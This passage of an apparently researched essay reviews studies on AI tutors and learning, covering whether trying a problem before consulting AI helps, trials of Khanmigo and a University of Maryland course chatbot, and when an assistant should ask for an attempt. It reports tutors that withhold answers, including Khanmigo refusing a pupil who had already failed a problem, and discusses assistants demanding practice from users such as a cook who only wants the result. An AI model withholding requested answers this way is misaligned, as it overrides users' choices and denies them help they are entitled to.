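None of these trials compared a tutor that never gives the answer with one that gives it after a few hints. GPT Tutor and the guiding version of ChatGPT always withheld the answer, while NUMI eventually showed solutions, but the trials differed in too many other ways to compare their results. The best reason to reveal the answer eventually is therefore still the laboratory finding that learners need a correction after a failed attempt.

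Tests after a delay are rare in this field. Adak and colleagues reviewed roughly 88 studies from work up to the end of August 2026, and only one met their standard for transfer or delayed retention. In 49 of the others, the strongest evidence was a judgment of the tutor's teaching quality, such as whether its replies identified a mistake or offered useful guidance. In another 17, it was a measure of what learners did during the task. Some of the 88 never set out to measure learning, but even among the 34 that reported an outcome for the learner or the task, only that one study met the standard.

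The exam came at the end of a 90-minute session, which makes it closer to Roediger and Karpicke's five-minute test than to the later ones that reversed its result. A test a week later might have shown GPT Tutor's students ahead of the textbook group, or GPT Base's students further behind.

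## Does it help to think before consulting the AI?

People who think about a question before looking up the answer usually remember or apply the answer better. In the most careful experiments, which used web search, the gain was six to nine percentage points. Experiments with AI mostly found the same, but nearly all of them tested people soon after practice, and some changed more than whether people thought first or used the AI first. Making students read before they could use an AI tutor didn't help. For people who just want a good decision now, starting without the AI can help or hurt, depending on how much time they have.

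Most of the tutoring trials can't show whether thinking first helps, because they required everyone to try first or changed several features of the tutor at once. A direct test has to vary whether people try before they get help, while keeping the help the same.

### Thinking before searching the web

Giebl (2023), in *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, reports an experiment in which 240 students at the University of California, Los Angeles learned some basic programming. They first read about variables, if-statements and loops, with examples that used one student's grade. They then faced a task that required sorting a whole class by grade, which takes a list. They had not yet learned about lists.

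Half of the students tried the task for four minutes, then had six minutes with a web page that explained lists. The other half had the page for all ten minutes. Everyone believed they had found the page through Google, but the researchers had written it, so both groups saw the same content. The page included a worked solution to a similar problem, in which a program sorts drivers' speeds into warnings, tickets and arrests.

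Nobody solved the task before seeing the page. After a ten-minute break, the students who had tried it first got 56% of the test questions right, and the others got 50% (d = 0.31). Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%. The questions asked students to choose code for small new tasks, which makes the result more relevant to the fractions pupil than a test of memory for facts would be. The comparison was also fair on time, since the students who tried first had 40% less time with the explanation.

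Trying the task first improved students' scores on the material they had read beforehand, as well as on the new material. They probably had to recall the earlier lesson to start the task, so part of the gain may be ordinary retrieval practice. Among students with a little programming experience, those who tried first scored 64% and the others 55%. Among complete beginners, the scores were 48% and 46%. The larger gain among the more experienced students could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that an attempt mainly helps people who know enough to make a sensible one.

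Giebl and colleagues also ran four experiments with trivia questions. Students searched Google immediately for some questions, but for others they had to spend at least five seconds on a guess first. They then played Tetris for ten minutes and took a memory test. The table shows the results for hard questions, which students could rarely answer at the start.

| Experiment | Students | Remembered after searching at once | Remembered after thinking first |
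|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 35% | 44% |
| 2a | 67 | 39% | 47% |
| 2b | 44 | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 223 | 52% | 59% |

The researchers dropped students who admitted they hadn't followed the instructions, but every student was asked to guess first on some questions and not on others, so dropping someone removed them from both sides of the comparison. Guessing added a few seconds per question. With easy questions, thinking first made no difference in the first three experiments. Students remembered more than 80% of those answers either way, and many answers probably came to mind even when the instructions didn't ask for a guess.

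Experiment 3 also included questions where the answer appeared on the screen, which is closer to what an AI assistant does. Guessing first raised memory for hard answers from 46% to 50%, a gain of four points, compared with seven for web search. People who searched had to type the question, find the answer and copy it out, so they did more with the answer. The benefit of thinking before asking a chatbot could therefore be closer to four points.

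In the same experiment, 75% of students chose one of the two methods that began with a guess as the best for memory, although 78% said that in daily life they look things up straight away. They had just tried all the methods, which may have influenced their opinion. Still, the main reason people skip guessing doesn't seem to be that they don't know it helps.

In later experiments, Giebl made guessing easier by showing the first one, two or three letters of the answer. Thinking first still led to better memory than searching right away, and the number of letters didn't change the size of the benefit. For trivia, at least, an assistant could give a small clue when it asks for a guess.

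### Trying before an AI explains

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had about 1,200 adults practise high-school mathematics problems, then solve similar ones without help. During practice, some had to try each problem before seeing the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, and others also got an explanation from GPT-4. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and practised on just two problems.

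People learned more from explanations than from answers alone, and those who had tried the problems first benefited most. In a talk about the experiment, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, called the advantage of trying first substantial but gave no figure. Everyone worked on the problems at some point, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of whether order matters. People who saw the explanation before trying also learned from it, which suggests that a good explanation is useful even to someone who hasn't made an attempt.

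Kumar and colleagues also found that people solved the test problems using the strategies they had been shown. The standard version of GPT-4 tended to give correct but obscure formulas. A version told to act like a human tutor suggested easier methods, such as choosing a value for an unspecified number, and seemed to help slightly more. An assistant therefore has to choose its method carefully, even after the user has tried the problem, because the user may well adopt it.

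In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who got correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer. The effect was milder than in the statistics experiment, where a chatbot's planted errors cut practice accuracy by more than half. An explanation of 7/8 − 1/2 could still teach the method if it finds the common denominator but gets the subtraction wrong, though probably not if it subtracts the denominators.

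### A very large gain in a statistics course

Akgun and Toker adapted the programming experiment for ChatGPT and a university statistics course. Students first learned the one-way chi-square test, which checks whether the counts in a set of categories differ from the expected counts. In the next class, they had to find out whether the strength of employees' passwords depended on their department, which requires a two-way test they hadn't learned.

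One group wrote answers to questions about the problem, such as how to calculate the expected counts, before using ChatGPT. The other group used ChatGPT immediately. Both had the same suggested prompts and had to answer comprehension questions in their own words. Both groups then took an 11-question test on a new but similar problem.

Among the 60 students analyzed, those who tried first scored an average of 91.9 out of 100, and the others averaged 78.6. The effect size of 1.54 is about five times the one in Giebl's programming experiment, although the designs were very similar. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 94% of the others. Very few changes to teaching have effects that large, which is a reason to look for other causes.

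Selection could explain some of the gap between the groups, but not most of it. Akgun and Toker excluded students who hadn't answered the questions before using ChatGPT, and only the group that tried first had such questions. A similar problem exaggerated the first fractions result by Liu and colleagues. Akgun and Toker excluded 12 of the original 73 students for technical problems or for not following instructions, and later removed one unusual score from the group that tried first. Even if all 13 had been that group's weakest members, removing them would have raised its average by only about half a standard deviation.

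Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Akgun and Toker don't report how long each group worked. If students answered the questions and then spent as long with ChatGPT as everyone else, they had more practice in total. Giebl avoided this problem by subtracting the four minutes of trying from the reading time.

The questions may also have shown students what to look for. They covered the main ideas of the two-way test, which the final test was likely to cover too. In the essay experiment by Richland and colleagues, knowing the questions accounted for about half of the benefit.

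The next semester's results also suggest that 1.54 is too high. Akgun and Toker gave another class the same written questions, problem and test. The students who answered the questions before using ChatGPT averaged 85.7, about six points below their counterparts in the first study, a drop equal to nearly half of the original gap. This study had no group that went straight to ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gain would have remained.

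The study was designed to compare the fixed questions with an AI coach that adapted its questions to each student's replies. The coach's students averaged 83.6, which was not reliably different from the fixed-question group's average. In a third study, with 87 students choosing between statistical models, the coach's students did better, at 76.9 against 69.7, and reported more interest and enjoyment. Akgun and Toker suggest that adaptive questions help more when a task has no set procedure. That is plausible, but the topic and the test also changed between the studies. For calculations, a short fixed list of questions seems to be enough.

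### Practice over the following weeks

All three studies ended with a test in the same session as the ChatGPT activity, so they can't show whether any gain lasted. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed 89 students for seven weeks. Everyone began by trying questions from an AI coach, which withheld the solutions, and then had ordinary instruction. The researchers then randomly assigned students to three ways of practising with AI, each with three sessions spread over the seven weeks.

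| Practice with the AI | Final score | Effort during practice (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions adapted to earlier answers, with feedback | 78.2 | 0.85 |
| Fixed recall questions, without feedback | 74.6 | 0.74 |
| Students asked whatever they liked | 67.3 | 0.49 |

The 11-point difference in final scores between adaptive questions and free use was large (d = 0.92). The other differences in final scores could be due to chance. Students in all three groups exchanged about the same amount of text with the AI, but two people who rated the chat logs found less evidence of reasoning among students who used it freely.

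Every student had tried questions before the instruction, so this experiment can't show that trying first has a lasting benefit. It does provide evidence that having an AI quiz people on what they have learned works better than letting them ask it questions. This is the ordinary testing effect, observed in a real course after a delay of weeks. It also suggests that an assistant that asks for one attempt and then answers questions freely may miss much of the possible benefit.

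### Starting with one's own ideas

Designing a product, unlike solving a fractions problem, has no single right answer, and an early suggestion from an AI could steer designers away from ideas they would otherwise have had. In *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026), 196 university students improved an existing product and then invented a new one. For the first task, one group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to come up with ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Everyone worked alone on the second task.

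On the first task, the students with free use of ChatGPT produced the most creative solutions. When they had to work without it, they did no better than students who had never had it. Students who thought first gained nothing on the first task, but their later inventions were more creative than those of either other group.

This result is unusual because people who used AI in a particular way became better at a different task than people who had practised without it. By contrast, students who used GPT Tutor did no better on their exam than students with books and notes.

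The order may not be the main reason, because the students also received guidance on how to use ChatGPT. Students with free use most often told it to produce the solution, while those who thought first more often used it to improve their own ideas. This difference statistically accounted for part of their later advantage in originality. If that explanation is right, an assistant that asks for the user's ideas would also need to develop them, because replacing them with its own, even if those were better, would lose much of the benefit.

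### Waiting is different from trying

Some designs delay access to the AI without asking the user to produce anything. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected such a delay to help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test. One group had only the text. A second could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use it only after ten minutes of reading.

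| Access to the AI tutor | Test score compared with text only | Average reading time before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 minutes | 0.34 SD higher | 5.7 minutes |
| Last 15 minutes | 0.13 SD higher, possibly chance | 11.2 minutes |

Students who had to wait before consulting the AI scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those with free access. If the delay had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6.6% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that waiting is harmful. It also doesn't support the researchers' preregistered prediction that waiting would help.

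Most students didn't need the delay to make them read first. Those with free access still read for nearly six minutes before their first question, and they asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think these students' confusion had built up while they couldn't ask anyone. The delay also cut ten minutes from their time with the tutor, so the order of reading and asking may not be what mattered.

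These students also had no exercises to hand over to the AI. Like the students at Middlebury, they were preparing for a test they hadn't seen, so early access gave them little chance to skip the work the test would require. Students with early access during fractions homework can have the AI do the exercises and miss the practice.

On average, students thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor, but those who had to wait gained less than those with free access. They were still about as confident as the students with free access, and they enjoyed their preparation more than students with only the text.

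A timer alone is a poor substitute for asking for a first step, because reading for ten minutes doesn't require a pupil to recall or produce anything. A pupil who has to read about common denominators before the chat window opens hasn't attempted 7/8 − 1/2. In the pretesting experiments, the comparison group did extra reading.

### Reasoning under time pressure

Working alone first takes time that people with a deadline may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 American adults to imagine they were on a city council. A company that had polluted the local water was offering to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

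Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, with access to all the documents, was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for made-up information, writing errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarized as many of the documents as they could from memory.

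| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. They also scored higher than people who never had it, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who got it late had little more than three minutes to use it, and 38% of them said they barely used it or didn't use it at all.

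With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about a point higher. None of the differences between individual groups was reliable, so the experiment is only weak evidence that starting alone produces better essays when there is plenty of time. It is much stronger evidence that the effect of starting alone depends on how much time people have. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added three to four points for people who started alone, but only about one point for people who started with the chatbot.

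The groups that had the chatbot for the first or last third make the fairest comparison, because they had equal time with it and equal time alone. After losing the chatbot, the early group still had 20 of its 30 minutes left. Yet its essays contained hardly more arguments of their own (ones the chatbot hadn't mentioned) than essays written in 10 minutes. The group that started alone added about two. Most people with early access had used the chatbot to summarize or clarify the documents, not to write the essay. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even this use fixed people's attention on the ideas they saw first.

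Getting the chatbot at the end made the essays less one-sided, though it didn't raise their scores above those of people who worked entirely alone. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also given. One of them had just asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. For a user with enough time, an assistant may be most useful as a second opinion on a finished draft.

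Another experiment had a similar result on a creative task. Zhi and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues in which people who used a language model throughout a writing task came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who used it only in the second half.

Most of these results concern the quality of work people produced with AI available for some of the time. The recall scores are closer to a measure of learning. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, and those who got it late fell in between. Participants didn't have to make another decision without the chatbot afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether any group became better at reasoning. Their ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, so users probably wouldn't notice how the timing of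 AI access affects them.

### Committing to an answer before seeing advice

Other researchers ask people to make a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation, mainly to stop them from accepting bad advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who made decisions about meals with help from a simulated AI. In one version, people chose for themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. In others, they had to wait for the recommendation or ask for it. People were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong with these designs than when they were immediately shown a recommendation and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

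Agudo and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024, when people judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, especially when people saw it before making their own judgment. A person who has already reached a conclusion can compare the advice with it, and a disagreement gives them a reason to check. But someone who has committed to a wrong answer may be slower to accept good advice.

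An AI can improve people's decisions without improving their skills. Gajos and Mamykina showed this in 2022 with three experiments on nutrition. When people chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they made better decisions but didn't learn about nutrition. The same happened when they saw both before choosing. People did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left them to work out the decision themselves.

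This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where people who tried first learned the most from explanations. One possible reason is that someone choosing a meal can compare their choice with the AI's and switch if they differ, without reading the explanation closely. The mathematics participants needed a method for solving a new problem next. If so, an assistant designed to teach should give the user something to do with the explanation, such as finding the mistake in their own attempt.

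The answer to the full homework problem, (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, is 5/16, but someone who subtracts the numerators and denominators separately gets 5/6. A cook who commits to 5/6 and then sees 5/16 will probably notice the disagreement and measure out the right amount, which is all the cook needs for that meal. A pupil who makes the same mistake and then copies down 5/16 has corrected the homework, but may subtract the denominators again in the exam.

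## What happens when AI tutors are introduced in ordinary courses?

Most students hardly use AI tutors. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, middle-school pupils made small gains when their remedial mathematics sessions switched to practice software with an AI tutor. But they seldom wrote to the tutor, and the software might have produced the same gains without it. At the University of Maryland, students got lower grades when their instructors added an AI assistant to the course. Only about 15% of those students used it, so the assistant is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

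Most trials of tutors that give hints lasted between one session and a few weeks, and researchers or teachers made sure students had the tutor in front of them. A school that buys a tutor needs students to keep using it for months.

### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two school years following 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, the district that also hosted the NUMI experiment. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and instructional videos, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software.

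Khanmigo withholds answers. A pupil stuck on 7/8 − 1/2 could open a chat window or click a button marked "Tutor Me", and would get a hint or a question about the next step.

The researchers measured learning with the district's regular mathematics test, which pupils take three times a year. Over the two years, pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the others (p < 0.10). The extra gain was 0.02 in the first year, when they averaged 5.7 hours of practice, and 0.08 in the second, when they averaged 10.8 hours. The first-year extra gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the years.

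These averages include pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For a pupil who stayed for the whole second year, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasizes this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, and notes that the organization didn't design or run the trial. The 0.14 estimate comes from rescaling the average result, so it is too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. It also measures the effect of the whole program rather than the tutor alone.

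The trial can't show how much the tutor contributed, because the grades with Khanmigo also had exercises matched to each pupil's latest test score and followed a more uniform session plan than the other grades. To isolate the tutor's effect, the trial needed a third group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. It also needed a fourth group, with a tutor that gave answers, to test whether withholding them was right.

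Oreopoulos and Low use earlier estimates of Khan Academy's effect without AI in place of a third group. The estimated gain is 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classes that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. The actual gain was 0.08, so practice alone could account for all of it. The tutor may still have contributed, because the earlier research also found smaller gains for weaker pupils, and this trial included only weaker pupils. But close supervision could explain a better-than-average gain equally well.

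In the grades that used Khan Academy, pupils who mastered more skills each week had higher scores, but those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not, once the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. I think this is weaker evidence against the tutor than it looks, because if a chat helped a pupil master a skill, the adjustment would hide that benefit.

The test also raises some doubt, because Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on it to choose their exercises, so the practice may have suited this test especially well. Khan Academy doesn't use Tennessee's state exam this way, but the researchers didn't yet have its results. The software costs about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

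### What pupils wrote to the tutor

For 563 pupils in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match every message to the exercise the pupil was doing. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. An exercise session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

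| Type of message | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row is hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because a tutor that asks questions invites short answers. If Khanmigo asks which denominator 7/8 and 1/2 could share, "8" is a good reply, but the pupil may have thought hard about it or guessed.

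The 17% figure doesn't necessarily mean that pupils avoided help in the other sessions. Some will have spotted their own mistake, which is useful practice, and others may have asked the adult leading the group. But these pupils were all in remedial sessions, so more of their mistakes than that probably called for an explanation.

In one exchange that the researchers paraphrase, a pupil demanded the answer because the program had already marked the problem wrong and redoing it seemed pointless. Khanmigo is designed to resist such requests. Yet the laboratory research suggests showing pupils the correct answer after they have tried and failed. An assistant that can't distinguish this request from an attempt to skip the work will refuse both.

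In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open by itself soon after the page loaded. The share of sessions with a message didn't detectably change, so pupils were staying away for some reason other than the effort of opening the tutor. Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters". After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts up during practice without waiting for the pupil.

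### A human helper for an AI reading tutor

If motivation is the problem, adding a person might help. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two school districts with an AI platform that gave young children stories and feedback on their reading. All 355 children had time set aside for it, normally at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some used it alone, while others, chosen at random, worked with a human helper. The helper was a staff member in the after-school program and an older pupil in the in-school program.

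The helpers began with a ten-minute chat, encouraged the children, sorted out technical problems and ended with a few minutes of reflection, but they didn't teach reading. The chat and reflection left about 15 minutes for the platform, half as long as the other children had. The table adds the estimated effect of a helper to the average for children working alone.

| Program | Minutes per week, alone | Minutes per week, with a helper | Stories per week, alone | Stories per week, with a helper |
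|---|---|---|---|---|
| After school | 2.2 | About 3 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| In school | 5.2 | About 10 | 1.14 | 2.06 |

Helpers raised the number of stories by 71% and 80%, despite the shorter time available. But the platform's provider says children usually start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week, and even the children with helpers averaged a third of that or less. Over the whole trial, a helper added about 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 in the other, and reading scores didn't improve in either.

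Both groups had the platform, so the trials can't show whether the AI taught anyone to read. Carly Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." Of the children assigned to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Those who did use it were more likely to be strong pupils already, so an average gain among users would be weak evidence about the children the schools most wanted to help.

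### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built a chatbot that answers questions from course materials the instructor selects. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost wanted a study of it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In fall 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses. The university recruited the 30 instructors through an open call for volunteers, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

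*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 students. The main comparison uses only sections of the same course, and the second comparison also includes groups of similar courses.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 0.37 SD lower | 0.29 SD lower (p < 0.10) |
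| Recorded participation on the course website | 0.90 SD lower | Similar drop |
| Days active on the course website | 0.51 SD lower | Similar drop |

Recorded participation includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation college students as for others. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger estimate for grades, but the newer version gives both.

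The paper is mostly about an assistant that gave answers, despite its title. Instructors could choose a tutor mode, where the chatbot guided students towards the answer, or a direct-instruction mode, where it gave the answer. Direct instruction was the default, and only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode. The researchers say that their results concern the assistant as instructors set it up, not tutoring with more guidance. The trial therefore provides no real evidence about withholding answers.

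It also isn't clear that the results show the chatbot's effect. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argued in October 2026 that several of the paper's main claims were unsupported or wrong. His most relevant objection here is that students used the chatbot so little that he would have expected no effect on average. Only about 15% of the students who had the chatbot ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so for a single session.

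A rough calculation supports this objection. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, then

effect on users = average effect ÷ share who used it = −0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD.

A loss of that size would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class, often after just one conversation. For participation, the same calculation gives a loss of about six standard deviations, which is not believable.

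Some other difference between the two sets of classes must therefore account for most of the gap. The university's summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the chatbot and didn't use it. An official chatbot may have changed how instructors taught or made students feel freer to use ChatGPT. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say readers have to take the wider AI environment into account. But homework scores stayed the same or fell. If many more students had been copying answers from another AI, those scores should have risen, as practice scores did with GPT Base in Turkey.

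Chance may also explain the result. The trial had thousands of students, but the researchers randomized only 30 instructors, and the comparison within courses uses even fewer. Instructors decide how strictly to grade and how many quizzes and discussions to put on the website. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but not between instructors. A few strict graders in one group could lower its average, and statistical tests can understate this uncertainty when there are few groups. Oreopoulos and Low ran extra checks for that reason, even though they had 53 groups.

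Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. When quizzes and assignments count towards the grade, students who skip them lose marks even if they know the material.

I find Bartanen's argument about use convincing. The results are a reason for the university to look closely at those classes, but they aren't good evidence that answering students' questions lowered their grades by a third of a standard deviation. The low use is much better established, and it isn't unique to Maryland or to schools. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, presented in April 2026, a similar tutor in a university marketing course made no significant difference to performance, interest or confidence, and students who used it more often didn't do better.

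### Do students avoid tutors because they withhold answers?

Some students clearly dislike being guided rather than given the answer. Several pupils quoted in the Khanmigo trial pressed for the answer, and students in the Chinese trial used standard ChatGPT more than the guiding version. That difference was modest, though, and it is the only evidence here from a randomized comparison of how much students use the two kinds of tutor.

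The Maryland chatbot gave answers by default, and 85% of students still never opened it, which is a good reason to doubt that withholding answers explains most of the low use. In the reading trials, the children's task was to read stories, so there were no answers to withhold. Educational software also had low use long before language models. Barshay describes a "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such programs as much as their makers recommend.

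One AI tutor did better on this measure, though the target was low. Barshay reports that about half of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, a mathematics program whose tutor can talk with pupils aloud. Teachers chose and assigned the problems, which may have mattered more than the voice. Only 6% of pupils used the program for half an hour a week. Those who met the two-problem target scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who did less. But this wasn't a randomized trial, so keener pupils may simply have solved more problems and scored higher.

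### Do they turn to a chatbot that will answer?

None of these trials directly measured whether students used other AI tools instead. Khanmigo's records contain only messages to Khanmigo, and the pupils were in supervised sessions where switching would have been difficult. Maryland students in both groups of classes could open ChatGPT whenever they liked. If many already did, that could help explain why they ignored the university's version.

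The best evidence that students switch to other AI tools is indirect. After ChatGPT's release, college students answered AI-solvable mathematics questions faster, but only in unsupervised work. This suggests that a guardrail on the school's own tutor protects learning mainly in the classroom, where students can't easily use another AI. For homework, the guardrail may only change which AI they use.

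Guardrails also have little effect when people have to opt in to them. The Maryland instructors had volunteered for a study of AI in teaching, yet nearly all of them left the default in place instead of switching on tutor mode. Students may be no more likely to choose extra guidance, and those who do may need it least.

In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students who were training to be tutors. In some lessons, trainees could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on what they would say to a pupil. They got it in about a third of the lessons that offered it, based on the counts for each lesson, although the paper's text gives the figure as two-thirds. Trainees who got the feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on a later exercise than those who didn't. But trainees who worked the way feedback-seekers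 typically do tended to score higher whether or not they got feedback. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a clear benefit in only two of the seven lessons.

### Does the AI displace other study?

An assistant that gives only good answers could still lower grades if students stopped doing the coursework because they had it. The drop in website participation at Maryland looks like this kind of displacement, but it occurred across whole classes and 15% of students used the chatbot, so displacement by the chatbot can't account for it. Students who used the chatbot were more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

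A trial with 2,440 secondary students gives better evidence that displacement depends on the design. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned students to different chatbots and recorded whether they completed a course module. A generic chatbot lowered the completion rate by 5.0 percentage points, while one tailored to the curriculum raised it by 9.7. Offering students the tailored chatbot also raised their scores on an immediate test, by only 0.06 standard deviations. The two chatbots probably differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that withholding answers kept students working.

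An AI tutor doesn't necessarily displace students' own effort, even when they can question it freely. In the Berlin textbook experiment, Fischer and colleagues found that the tutor didn't reduce the effort students put into reading. But those students were preparing for a test in a short session, so they had little to do except study. Over a whole term, students with phones have many more ways to use the time an assistant saves them.

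## When should an assistant ask for an attempt, and how can it be made to do so?

An assistant should ask for an attempt when the person wants or will need to do the task alone later. In most other cases it should answer at once. Instructing the model to withhold the answer often works, but a student who keeps pressing can sometimes get it anyway. One developer has therefore built a tutor in which a separate program decides how much help the model may give. The tutor's effect on learning is still unknown.

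### When an immediate answer is better

A cook who types (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 has asked a clear question and wants to get on with dinner. An assistant that replies by asking for a common denominator has decided for the cook that fractions are worth practising. Adults constantly choose which skills to keep up and which to leave to tools or other people, and they usually know their reasons better than the assistant does.

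An assistant shouldn't ask for an attempt when a request is urgent. Someone whose frying pan is on fire needs instructions immediately. Ordinary deadlines matter too, as in the city council experiment, where people with ten minutes wrote worse essays if they got access to the chatbot late. And if the person will never do the task alone, an attempt won't help them enough later to justify the time it takes.

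Making an attempt is also much harder for some people than for others. Each extra message takes longer for someone who types slowly because of a disability, and a request for an attempt may keep someone with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, from getting the answer at all. Hints also require reading. When Jangra and Muresan gave people AI-written hints on science questions, one participant saw no point in asking for them because the words in the question were already unfamiliar.

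The best reply is that a request shows only what someone wants at that moment. A pupil who asks for 5/16 at ten at night also wants to pass the exam. People can believe that guessing first is better for memory and still look things up straight away, as Giebl's students did. This is a good argument about the pupil, but it doesn't apply to the cook.

### When an attempt is worth asking for

An assistant has the clearest reason to ask for an attempt when a user says they want to learn, as in "help me understand fractions" rather than "what is this?" It also has reason to ask when the user is taking a course, because the teacher has set the exercise for practice and an exam will follow.

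Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggested that programmers who lean on AI may miss the practice they need to catch its mistakes. When deciding whether to ask for an attempt, an assistant should therefore consider whether the person may have to check the result alone, as well as whether they will do the task alone.

People who favour immediate answers can point out that someone who wants to learn may want a clear explanation, that beginners often do well with worked examples, and that a pupil in a course may already have solved the problem on paper. These are reasons to ask what the person has already done. People who favour immediate answers can also argue that checking matters less as models make fewer mistakes each year, and that people could practise finding errors in finished work without producing everything themselves. This argument seems weaker to the extent that rare mistakes can still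 have serious consequences, and people working with the faulty statistics chatbot seldom reported its errors.

### Is it paternalistic?

An assistant can ask for an attempt without being paternalistic, that is, without overriding the user's choice for the user's own good. If users can say "just tell me" and get the answer, the request delays them by a few seconds, which interferes with their choice much less than refusing to answer would.

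OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, similarly allows them to push back politely when a request seems to run against the user's interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". Models should also assume, without evidence to the contrary, that people have a weak preference for self-actualization, but that assumption can't override what they ask for. On this reading, ordinary ChatGPT may suggest an attempt but shouldn't insist on one.

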